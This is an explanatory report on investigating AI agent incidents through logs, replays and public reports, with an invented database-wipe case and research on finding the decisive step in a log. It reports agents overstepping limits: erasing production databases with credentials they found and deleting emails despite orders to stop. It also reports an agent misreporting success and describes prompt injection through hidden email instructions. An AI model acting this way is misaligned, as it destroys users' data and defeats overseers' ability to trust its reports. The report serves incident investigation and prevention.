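# Establishing the causes of AI agent incidents from logs, replays and public reports

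## AI agents, their incidents and what counts as a cause

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out through other software, and uses the result to choose the next one. Companies and individuals use agents to write and test code, change cloud servers, sort email and make payments. An agent's mistake can therefore do damage without a person first acting on bad advice. Since 2025, agents have deleted live databases, published internal files and entered computer systems without authorisation. Somebody then has to explain each incident, and the explanation affects whether the next step is to retrain a model, withdraw a password or discipline an employee.

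### Models, scaffolds and trajectories

A language model by itself turns text into more text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open AI models, describes the bare model as having no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. The scaffold is the software that turns the model into an agent by supplying its instructions, tools, memory of earlier steps and permissions. Hugging Face prefers to use "scaffold" only for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The wide sense of "scaffold" is the practical one for an investigator, who has to consider all the software around the model.

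A tool call is a structured request from the model, such as a shell command to run or a query to send to a database. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle for coding agents. The user states a task, the scaffold passes it to the model, and the model replies with a tool call. The scaffold may ask the user for approval, then executes the call and returns the result to the model, which issues another call. A session can go through hundreds of rounds. The model never touches a file or database directly, so for every harmful action, the model must have requested it and the scaffold must have executed it with whatever credentials the scaffold had.

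A trajectory (also called a "transcript" or "trace") is the ordered record of one run. It contains the messages, tool calls, results and, if the developer keeps it, the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers). Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may end its run by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

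### An invented incident in twelve steps

Real incidents have missing and disputed facts, so it helps to have one case in which everything is known. A developer asks a coding agent to repair a failed migration in the company's test environment. A migration is a script that changes the structure of a database. The test environment is a copy of the system where mistakes do little harm, while production is the live system with the customers' data.

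1. The agent reads the task and lists the project's files.
2. It opens the migration script that failed.
3. It reads a configuration file to learn how to connect to the database. The file holds a production credential.
4. It connects with that credential.
5. It sends a status query, asking which migrations the database has already received. The query returns an empty table.
6. It writes in its chain of thought that an empty table means a fresh database, and concludes that it is in the test environment.
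7. It runs the migration again. The database refuses, because tables with the same names already exist.
8. It finds a reset command in the project's documentation.
9. It runs the reset, which erases the production data.
10. It runs the migration, which now succeeds.
11. It repeats the status query, and the migration appears in the table.
12. It reports success to the developer.

Three facts are not in the trajectory. The status table was empty because the company had built its production database with an older tool that kept its records elsewhere. The scaffold had no rule requiring approval for a reset, and there was no separate backup.

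Saying that the agent "concluded" something at step 6 is shorthand for the text it produced and the behaviour that followed. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort agents' errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. They likewise caution that these categories describe visible flaws in output or behaviour and do not imply a human-like mental state.

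The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, has a similar entry from April 2026 about PocketOS, a company that serves car-rental businesses. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports that the company's coding agent hit a credential mismatch while working in a test environment, found an access token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database and its backups. PocketOS was luckier than the invented company because its hosting provider had its own backups.

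### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an agent's action caused harm or unauthorised effects outside its task. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident, but somebody stopped it or reversed it before it did harm, or it was harmless by luck. The run would have been a near miss if the scaffold had asked for approval at step 9 and the developer had noticed the server's name, or if the credential had expired the day before. An event is still an incident if the damage is repaired after the harm occurs, as when a company recovers its data after a day without a database.

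Official definitions make roughly the same distinction. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to harm, including near misses. Safety engineers investigate both. NASA (2000) did not count a close call as a mishap, but it required staff to report each one and look for its root causes, so that they could be fixed before a recurrence did serious harm. The same reasoning applies to agents, because everything up to step 8 could be identical in a near miss and a disaster.

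Researchers who count agent incidents define them differently, so their totals need reading with care. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) includes attacks that researchers demonstrated on a shipped product, even if no customer was harmed. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) also includes demonstrations but marks them separately from realised harm. Zhong and colleagues divide their 290 public reports of agents misusing files into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attack paths and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated impact. Their collection therefore contains 158, 207 or 290 incidents, depending on which groups a reader counts.

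### Four questions in one

"Why did it happen?" combines several questions. The agent chose the reset because of what it had read by step 9 and how the model tends to respond to such material. The reset was possible because a production credential was in a file the agent could open, and the scaffold ran the command without requiring anyone's approval. The damage was so large mainly because there was no backup. Who is responsible is a different kind of question, because the answer depends on duties and promises as well as events. Those who might be responsible include the person who stored the credential, the managers who went without a backup and the vendor of the agent.

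A true explanation of one part of an incident can easily be mistaken for an explanation of the whole. In February 2026 Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, which held years of course data, while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using the agent on a website. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it both plan and execute the changes. Kaya and colleagues add that the automated snapshots disappeared along with the database, and that the data was recovered a day later from a copy Amazon's support staff held internally. These accounts are compatible. Nolan's explains why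 the agent deleted the database, Grigorev's explains why it was able to and accepts some of the blame, and Kaya and colleagues' explains the extent of the loss.

Companies can benefit from the ambiguity, even unintentionally. Nolan reports that Amazon, in a statement about an outage that involved AI, said the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that the company's systems had allowed a "user error" to have "broader impact than it should have". That may all be accurate, but "user error" assigns responsibility and "broader impact" describes the size of the damage, so readers can't learn from either phrase what any AI tool did or why.

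The questions also call for different evidence. The best evidence so far about the agent's choice comes from experiments. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline and ran current models in the reconstructions. In 164 harmful sessions with two of the models, the agent never mentioned the hazard in its own text before the harmful step, although in 64 of them a tool had already returned output that showed it. Step 5 is a milder example, since an empty table is weak evidence.

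Permissions and guardrails determine what actions an agent can take. Zhong and colleagues found the model to be a cause in 168 of their 290 reports and the scaffold in 218, so at least 96 reports involve both. The two can be hard to separate. In 28 reports, the agent broke an instruction that had been lost from its working text when a long session was compressed. Zhong and colleagues classify these under the model, but note that a better model alone could not fix the problem because the instruction was no longer there to follow.

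The damage from an agent's mistake depends heavily on things unrelated to the agent's reasoning, and the same mistake can be recoverable on one system but permanent on another. Kaya and colleagues gave six small models tasks with hidden hazards in nine database systems, each in its default configuration. On Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, none of the 432 trials ended in permanent loss of protected data, compared with 15% on MySQL and SQLite. The gap is partly due to the test design. In more than half of all the trials with a loss, only a backup copy of one table was lost, and the set-up had cleared the log from which MySQL might have recovered data. The choice of model also mattered, since loss rates varied about as widely between models (3.0% to 16.8%) as between databases.

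### Contributing factors and root causes

A contributing factor is any condition that made an incident possible or more likely. The International Civil Aviation Organization's rules define it more fully, as an action, omission, event or condition whose absence would have reduced the probability of the accident or mitigated its consequences. IFALPA's *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), a position paper from the international federation of airline pilots, quotes this definition. The part about consequences is worth keeping because a missing backup would hardly count without it. The rules also specify that identifying a factor does not imply fault or liability, which keeps the question of responsibility separate from the other three.

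By this definition the invented incident has at least five contributing factors: the credential in the configuration file, the uninformative status table, the inference at step 6, the reset that needed no approval and the absence of a backup. If any of the first four had been absent, the data would probably have survived. This is uncertain because the formal but-for test depends on what would have happened otherwise, and an agent may act differently each time it runs. A backup would have made the deletion reversible but would not have prevented it.

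The root cause is the contributing factor that an investigation singles out to name or fix. Many safety researchers reject the term because it implies that events have a root to be found. Richard Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, calls attributing an accident to a root cause "fundamentally wrong" because overt failure requires multiple faults. IFALPA objects even to the word "cause" in final reports. It argues that the press often reads only the paragraph under that heading, which leaves the public with the impression of a few easily avoided errors. NASA's procedures, however, required investigations to identify root causes, in the plural, so that somebody would correct them.

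Somebody has to decide what to repair first, and a list of twenty factors doesn't settle that. But readers can mistake the choice of a cause for a discovery. Ezell and colleagues describe a chain in which system factors (design and training) and contextual factors (the task, tools and information at hand) lead to the agent's error, which is closest to the harm. An investigator can stop at any link. When a report names several causes, Wang and colleagues' catalogue records the one closest to the agent's decision, so deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target" even if the task was unclear. This rule is clear and fairly repeatable. Two AI models assigned the labels, and a third settled their disagreements. When the third model relabelled 72 of the incidents without seeing the earlier labels, it chose the same root cause for 55. But the rule would classify the invented incident as "wrong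 target" and would not count the credential or the missing backup. A catalogue that recorded the cheapest available fix would rank the causes of the same events differently.

Naming a single root cause can leave out other causes, and experiments give some idea of how often this happens. Wang and colleagues went back to the harmful step in 208 sessions and had the same model choose again, with one change to its input each time. In 62 of the sessions, two or more of these changes would each have at least halved the rate of harm.

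### One incident and many

Establishing the cause of a single incident is hard even with a complete trajectory. The record of the twelve steps shows their order, but not which steps depended on which. The empty table at step 5 may have led the agent to the reset, or the error at step 7 might have sent it there anyway, whatever its reasoning at step 6. The agent's own account may be wrong, and a rerun may come out differently by chance alone. Most outsiders do not have the trajectory. In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's production database, and people still explain it in several ways.

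Even a perfect method for finding the cause of a single incident would not show which causes are common, because most incidents never become public and those that do are not a fair sample. Kumar and colleagues describe their 487 records as a selected corpus, with no count of the agent runs that went well or went wrong unseen, and they decline to estimate failure rates from it. The catalogue of Wang and colleagues shows how much selection matters. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, accounts for 76 of the 89 attacks demonstrated by researchers but only 2 of the 72 incidents that did harm in the world. Among the 199 incidents that met the conditions for replication, out of 253 collected, the leading root cause is obeying untrusted instructions, with 82 cases. Among the 72 harmful incidents alone, it is "wrong target", with 23. Wang and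 colleagues acknowledge that even those 72 are cases that somebody thought worth writing about. Incidents that nobody reports, such as a wiped database that a small firm restores the same evening, appear in neither count.

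## Which records an investigation needs and who holds them

Even a widely reported incident can stay unexplained, because several organisations hold the records and some of those records disappear within days. In August 2025 Ezell and colleagues published a framework for working out which records would distinguish between an incident's possible causes. It divides these causes into three groups. System factors come with the agent and include the training data, the human feedback used in training, the scaffold and its system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request). Contextual factors come with the particular job, such as a vague task, a faulty tool or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are the mistakes the agent makes as a result, at any stage from observation to execution.

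In the invented incident, the lack of an approval rule is a system factor. The credential in the configuration file and the uninformative status table are contextual factors, and the inference at step 6 is an error of understanding. The missing backup has no obvious place in the framework, which is mainly about why agents act as they do, not why damage lasts.

### Three kinds of information

Activity logs record the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, including any filters or additional models. In Ezell and colleagues' scheme, user prompts and retrieved web pages help to identify only contextual factors, while the model's reasoning and actions are relevant to all three groups of causes. But a log can't show why a model tends to respond to certain material as it does, and it omits conditions that the agent never encountered, such as the missing backup.

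System documentation covers how the developer trained the model, what changed between versions and how the scaffold works. In severe cases investigators may also need access to the model itself to rerun it. These materials can show that a recent update introduced a problem, but on their own they provide only hypotheses about a particular run. For example, if a model learned from human ratings, an investigator has reason to look for faults in the ratings but no evidence that such a fault mattered.

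Tool records include each tool's version, its instructions, how the agent gained access to it, and its state before, during and after use. An investigator can learn from them whether a tool worked as described, but not how the agent interpreted the result.

EchoLeak was a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot through which an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public advisories don't make clear whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden text from the user's request or recognized it as malicious and complied anyway. A record of the model's reasoning might show which happened, and a change log would show what Microsoft fixed.

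Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report contain redacted logs, the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings and a description of the tools. Developers and deployers (the organisations that put an agent to use) would keep the complete logs, change histories and tool states, and give them to investigators on request. They would keep these records longer where agents do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions. The proposal is sensible but untested, because Ezell and colleagues work through only one case, EchoLeak, and had only public information about it.

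In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to extend the list to cover agents that an attacker has compromised. They add every read and write of the agent's memory, because an attacker may have planted a false entry long before the harm. They want reports to distinguish the tools available to an agent from those it used, and the supervision its designers intended from what it actually had. They also want a record of the identity used for each tool call, since an agent may act through its user's account or its own.

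### What to secure first

The table lists the main records in roughly the order an investigator should secure them. "Host" means the company that runs the servers or the database. The periods are typical and depend on settings.

| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the environment after the incident | What the agent changed or destroyed | User's company, host | Within hours, if staff restore or clean up |
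| Permissions, credentials and approval settings | What the agent could do, and under whose name | User's company, scaffold maker | Within hours or days, as staff revoke keys and tighten rules |
| State of the environment before the incident (snapshots, backups) | What the agent found | User's company, host | After days or weeks, or at once if the copy was stored with the data |
| Independent records (database audit logs, cloud account logs) | Which commands arrived, when and from which account | User's company, host | After days to months |
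| Prompts and system prompt | The task and rules the model received | User, scaffold maker, model developer | Sometimes during the session, otherwise often after 30 days |
| Tool inputs and outputs | What the agent requested and what came back | User, scaffold maker, model developer | Sometimes during the session, otherwise often after 30 days |
| Chain of thought | The text the model wrote before acting | Model developer; others may have a summary | The full text may never reach the user |
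| Model version and sampling settings | What to run again in a test | Scaffold maker, model developer | Settings go with the logs; the version goes when the developer retires it |

Sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Some systems also accept a seed, a number that makes those choices easier to repeat.

The figure of 30 days comes from the defaults of two large developers. Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days by default. Its Claude Code also keeps readable transcripts on the user's computer for 30 days, unless the user changes the period. OpenAI keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. A company that starts investigating after 30 days may find that all the ordinary copies have been deleted.

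Some transcripts are kept much longer. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a compliance service for organisations stores transcripts from employees' machines for six years by default, and transcripts from Anthropic's hosted Managed Agents remain until somebody deletes them.

Other customers have zero data retention, under which the developer does not normally store their content. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes an automated safety review, now in testing, that gives the company's staff only the category and severity of an alert. The customer has the content and decides whether to share it. Anthropic has announced a change for organisations with zero-retention workspaces, under which it deletes the covered data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged the data or the law requires the company to keep it. The exact terms are therefore worth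 checking after an incident.

### Gaps in the record

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches the limit, the scaffold or the developer's server replaces earlier material with a shorter version, a step called compaction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing without approval. The agent deleted hundreds of emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in its public incident monitor, attributes the deletions to the agent ignoring a safety rule. Yue, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said that the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the compaction "lost my original instruction".

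The two explanations call for different fixes, as in the cases of lost instructions that Zhong and colleagues found. To confirm Yue's explanation, an investigator would need the text that the model received after compaction. That text would also show whether the model received Yue's later messages telling the agent to stop. The lost instruction alone can't explain why the agent continued after those messages.

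Such text is not always readable. OpenAI's compaction service returns an encrypted item that is "not intended to be human-interpretable", and OpenAI tells programmers they can drop earlier messages to keep requests small. A company that drops them without saving them elsewhere is left with a record it can't read.

The chain of thought has also become harder to obtain. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* notes that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text. A different model writes the summary, and the newest models omit it unless the customer asks for it. Responses include an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which Anthropic's servers decrypt when the conversation continues. A saved transcript may therefore contain evidence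 that its owner can't read. For step 6 of the invented incident, a summary might include the conclusion that this was the test environment but omit the empty table that led to it.

A provider may shut down a model before anyone tries to rerun the incident. OpenAI announced 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, one of several dated versions with almost the same name. If a log gave only the name "GPT-3.5 Turbo", an investigator could not have known which version to test, even before that date.

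Repairs can also destroy evidence. When a company rushes to restore a lost database, the restore may overwrite the damaged copy. Staff also rightly revoke the credential the agent used, but unless someone records its permissions first, nobody can later establish what it allowed. Copying the damaged disk and the access settings before repairs would preserve this evidence, but customers would have to wait longer.

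The remaining gap concerns who writes the log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. It proposes letting only the scaffold write to the log, in storage that accepts new entries but prevents or reveals changes to old ones. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may itself alter logs to hide what it did. Even without an attacker, an agent's own record of a job can be incomplete. The agent's report of success at step 12, for example, omits the erased data.

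*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design that checks an agent's account of its work against independent records. The agent writes a structured account while three separate programs capture its tool calls, shell commands and file changes. After the session, another program compares the account with these records and gives it an accuracy score that the agent cannot write. The comparison can expose a command that the agent left out, but not a false reason for a command it reported, because the three programs capture only actions.

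### Tracing standards and retention rules

If every scaffold used its own log format, an investigator would have to learn a new format for each one. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, is developing common names and formats for agents' records. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had issued no official release by 21 August.

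OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommends recording the temperature and the name of the model that answered. It makes the system instructions, the messages to and from the model, and the tool definitions optional, and warns that the instructions and messages may contain sensitive information. With a trace recorded under the default settings, an investigator could therefore see that an agent called a model forty times at temperature 0, but could not read any of the text that either produced.

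*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing a hash of each tool's inputs and outputs as a compromise between privacy and evidence. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. An investigator who already has a candidate text can check whether it matches, but cannot recover an unknown text from the hash. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes a much fuller record, in which each entry would connect a tool call to the instruction behind it, the permissions in force, the rule that allowed it and the earlier outputs that influenced it. The links to earlier outputs require the most resources to record and search.

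*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes agent developers responsible for building the logging and deployers responsible for configuring and protecting it. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their records consistent.

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems it classes as "high-risk" to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* gives the same minimum for deployers.

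Pustozerova and colleagues point out that these articles don't require specific fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation between agents, and that six months may be too short to notice an attack prepared gradually. An amendment has postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The coding agent in the invented incident would probably not count as high-risk, so its records would depend on the company's own settings.

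### Was the table already empty?

Suppose an investigator of the hypothetical incident wants to know whether the status table was already empty before the reset at step 9. If it was, the agent drew a bad conclusion from a real observation. If it was not, either the agent made up the observation or a tool returned a false result.

The most direct record is the tool output from step 5, provided the scaffold recorded it rather than the agent. It would show that the query returned no rows at that moment. Even a hash of the output might be enough, because the investigator can compare it with the hash of an empty result. The current database can't help, because the reset and the new migration have replaced the table's contents. The agent's reasoning at step 6 can't settle the matter either, because its accuracy is in doubt.

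The query and the reset might still have gone to different databases, so the investigator should look for confirmation in the database's own records. An audit log of commands would show which database received each one, but such logs often omit query results. A transaction log can help because it records each change to the data. If it shows no change to the table between steps 5 and 9, a table that was empty at step 5 was still empty at step 9. If it goes back to the table's creation and shows that no rows were ever added, it proves the table was empty at step 9 without any of the agent's records. A snapshot from the night before would be nearly as good, but this company had none.

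These logs are useful only if they survived the reset, so they must be stored where the production credential can't erase them. Their entries also show which account was used, but not which agent used it. If other programs use the same credential, the investigator has to match the times in the database's log with those in the scaffold's, and the two clocks may not be in sync. Matching the times would not explain why the table was empty. For that, the investigator needs the older migration tool's records or a colleague who remembers the tool.

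## Finding the decisive step in a log

An investigator with a complete log still has to find where the run went wrong. The invented incident has only twelve steps, but the 1,140 failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* (2026) average 156. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to find the decisive step in a log, a task they call automated failure attribution. In most of their test cases, an agent gave a wrong answer or left a job unfinished, and few cases involve harm. Researchers also define the decisive step in different ways.

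### Three definitions

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error at step t of a failed run decisive if the run would succeed once the mistaken action was replaced with a correct one and the later actions were adjusted to be correct too. Everything before step t stays the same. If several errors pass this test, the earliest is the decisive one. In symbols, with Z = 1 for a run that fails and Z = 0 for one that succeeds, the decisive step is the smallest t for which Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at t) = 0.

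In the invented incident, "failure" means the loss of the production data. Correcting the inference at step 6 would have saved the data, because an agent that had identified the production database would have had no reason to reset it. Step 6 is therefore the decisive step, unless connecting with the production credential at step 4 was already a mistake. Whether it was depends on how clearly the configuration file labelled the credential, and two careful annotators could disagree about that.

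The definition can treat a mistake as decisive even if the agent would have fixed it without help a moment later. If everything after the correction is also correct, then correcting the first mistake in a run always leads to success, provided the task was possible. LongRCA Bench avoids this problem because its annotators, according to *CoLFA* (2026), look for the earliest uncorrected error that led to the failure.

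*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the "first unrecoverable failure". Its annotators mark every failure in a run, then work backwards from the end to the earliest one from which the agent does not recover. But an agent may not recover from a failure even when it could have. The agent in the invented incident never corrected its inference, so the annotators' procedure leads to step 6. In the ordinary sense of "unrecoverable", the decisive step is step 9, because the data was intact until the reset and the error message at step 7 gave the agent a chance to reconsider.

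Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, choose the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. This is step 9, since the agent could still have stopped after step 8. If the agent could have restored a backup, even step 9 would not have made the loss inevitable. The decisive step in this sense depends on the environment as well as on the agent's choices.

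Chen and colleagues add a rule for systems with built-in checks. If a later component is responsible for catching a mistake and misses it, the decisive step is the missed check. For example, if the scaffold had required a second model to approve the reset, and that model had approved it, the approval would be the decisive step.

These differences affect how runs are labelled in practice. Barke and colleagues relabelled 44 runs from Zhang and colleagues' dataset and chose the same step in only 16. In one run, the original label was step 3, where a web-browsing agent couldn't access the documents it needed. Barke and colleagues chose step 33. By then the system had switched to a file-reading agent, which downloaded the file but tried to open it at a path that didn't exist. Even that error may not have made failure inevitable, since a later step could have used the right path.

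### From 14% to about half

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles take turns on a task. The tasks were questions that required research on the web or in files. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, whose logs have at most ten steps. People designed the other system, Magentic-One, by hand, and its logs have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures.

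The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways: all at once, one step at a time until it found a mistake, or in halves, with the model repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading everything at once was best for identifying the responsible agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, while reading step by step was best for identifying the step, with 14.2%. Random guessing would have found the step 19% of the time in the short logs and 4% in the long ones. When GPT-4o wasn't given the correct answer to the task, all three methods did worse than chance on the short logs.

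Some of the difficulty came from the prompts. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps and reminded GPT-4o of the annotators' guidance, which raised its step accuracy on the long logs from 6% to 24%.

Newer models do better still. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models found the labelled step in 43–52% of the short logs and 25–39% of the long ones, so every model was wrong on most long logs. The reported percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long logs. At that size, one long log changes a model's score by almost four percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little.

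Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models' internal activations contain information about the decisive step that is missing from their answers. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, to pick out the labelled step. For a small open model, Qwen 7B, the probe was right on 48% of the short logs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. The researchers then strengthened the link between the parts of the model that attend to the failing step and the parts that produce the answer. With this technique, which they call grafting, the model's own answers were right 30% of the time.

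Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the models contain more information about the decisive step than appears in their answers. Another possible explanation is that the probe used its labelled examples to learn where these annotators tend to place the decisive step, which a prompted model could not do. Grafting also relies on labelled examples to choose which parts of the model to connect. Neither technique would help an investigator who can reach a commercial model only through its normal interface, because both require access to the model's internals.

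### Constraints, graphs and full traces

AgentRx, a program by Barke and colleagues, checks each step of a run against constraints. It generates these from the descriptions of the agent's tools, any written policy and the events of the run so far. In one customer-service run, the agent said that 11 T-shirt options were available, and AgentRx generated a constraint that checked this number by counting the options in the tool's output. The program gives the violations and the evidence for them to a language model, which names the decisive step. In the invented incident, the task concerned the test environment, so a constraint could require every database connection to go to the test server, and the first violation would be at step 4.

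The benefit varied across the 115 failed runs in the AgentRx benchmark. In 29 retail customer-service runs, step accuracy was 32% with a plain prompt to GPT-5 and 54% with the best version using the same model. In 42 cloud-incident runs, the plain prompt already reached 81%, because half the logs had three steps or fewer. A checklist of failure types, without any constraints, gave the best result there, at 83%. Accuracy did not improve on the full set of 44 Magentic-One runs, though it rose from 42% to 47% on the 27 with at most 50 steps. The evidence for constraints therefore comes mainly from the retail runs, the only group with a written policy for the agent to follow.

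*AGENTTRACE* (Zhaohui Geoffrey Wang, 2026) describes a much faster program that analyses logs without a language model. It builds a graph of the agents' actions, with edges that connect consecutive actions by one agent, messages with their recipients, and data with the actions that use it. Starting from the visible error, the program follows the edges backwards and scores each action it reaches. It ranked the right step first in 94.9% of 550 failures, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4.

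Those failures were artificial, however. Each had 8 to 15 steps and one planted bug, and 60% of the bugs were at step 2 or 3. A version of the program that scored only an action's position was right 87.3% of the time. Wang argues that early planning errors also do disproportionate damage in real systems, which is plausible, but this test can't show it. In the graph, 61% of the edges connect consecutive actions, so it mainly shows the order of the actions.

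More complete logs help more reliably. Chen and colleagues recorded everything each component received and produced in 220 failures from three systems. GPT-4o, given tools for looking up individual steps, found the decisive step 30% of the time with full traces and 17% with outputs alone. Removing only the inputs reduced accuracy to 19%, so most of the benefit came from seeing what each component received. OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out prompts, so traces recorded with them would lose that benefit. Chen and colleagues also estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed from its logs, which contain only outputs.

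### Why the task is hard

An early error can look harmless until much later. An early wrong assumption may read like any other sentence, without the error message that a failed command leaves. In the Magentic-One runs that Chen and colleagues studied, accuracy was 52% when the decisive step was in the last third of the log and 8% when it was in the first third.

Correcting any one of several steps may also be enough to fix the outcome. *DeFA* (2026) describes a run from Who&When in which one agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another compared two rankings at step 16, and the system gave the resulting count at step 19. The labelled step is 16, but correcting the count at step 19 would also have produced the right answer. *SIRCA* (2026) points out that a test based only on the final outcome makes the step where an error began hard to distinguish from the steps that passed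 it on. Choosing the earliest step is a convention for breaking such ties.

Human annotators also find it hard to choose the decisive step. Zhang and colleagues' experts were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. Chen and colleagues measured agreement on the step at 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When labels and found 14 uncertain. In nine of these, the system had started again with a new plan, so each attempt had its own errors. In seven, there was no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so its low score on the uncertain cases may be due as much to the labels as to the model.

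Replacing the experts with models does not remove the disagreement. *ReCast* (2026) used three language models to label 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766, and 384 needed manual review.

Most labels of decisive steps come from reading the log. An annotator who calls a step decisive is predicting what would have happened otherwise, and usually nobody tests the prediction. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested for points of no return in simulated airline and retail customer service, where success depends on the final state of a database. For each point in a failed run, they used replay to check whether the correct actions could still bring the database to the required state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had a step after which this was impossible.

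In the other 530, the agent gave up with the goal still within reach. By convention, the researchers labelled the point where it gave up as decisive, and this was usually the last step. In three groups made up mostly of such failures, always choosing the last step, without reading the log, was right 67% to 96% of the time. When the researchers told a model acting as judge about the convention, its accuracy on one group rose from 41% to 85%, because most of its errors had come from using a different definition of "decisive".

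The share of failures with a true point of no return varies widely. It was 2% for one model on retail tasks and 87% for another on a newer set of telecom tasks. A high score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of performance on another unless this share is reported for both.

### Correcting a step and continuing the run

Ma and colleagues' program, DoVer, tests a suspected step directly. It divides a log into separate attempts at the task, and a language model proposes a faulty step for each. DoVer edits the plan or an instruction at that step, then runs the system from there three times. If at least two of the three succeed, it counts the hypothesis that the step was at fault as validated. If the agents follow the correction but make little further progress, it counts the hypothesis as refuted.

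In one refuted case, the model's explanation for the failure was that a web-browsing agent had not found a data file. The agent had already opened the file. When DoVer told it to open the file again, it did, and the run still failed. Someone who only read the log might have accepted the model's explanation.

Many tests are inconclusive. On 63 attempts at relatively easy tasks, DoVer validated 35% of the hypotheses and refuted 24%, with 29% inconclusive and the rest partly validated. On 72 attempts at harder web tasks, 67% were inconclusive. The agents often could not carry out the correction. For example, one agent was told to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool to do so.

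A successful repair shows that an intervention at that step was enough to rescue the run, but not that the agent made an error there, because the new instruction may have contained a better idea than the agent would have had by itself. In the invented incident, an instruction at step 8 to check the server's name would probably have prevented the data loss, although the agent was not wrong to read the documentation then. Ma and colleagues found that several repairs could each rescue the same run, and concluded that finding a single decisive step is often the wrong goal.

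Chen and colleagues used reruns in a more limited way. Their method corrects up to three suspected steps and checks the next three steps of the run. This raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%. Such a short rerun can show whether the immediate problem goes away, but it does not test their own definition, which concerns every continuation to the end of the run.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) measures how far changing a step shifts the distribution of outcomes. It divides credit between interacting steps using Shapley values, which average a step's effect over the different combinations of other steps that could be changed with it. In an artificial case, two jointly responsible steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step received about 0. These scores describe the case more faithfully than a single label would, but Shah validated the method on artificial models with known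 causes, and applying it to a real agent would require many reruns.
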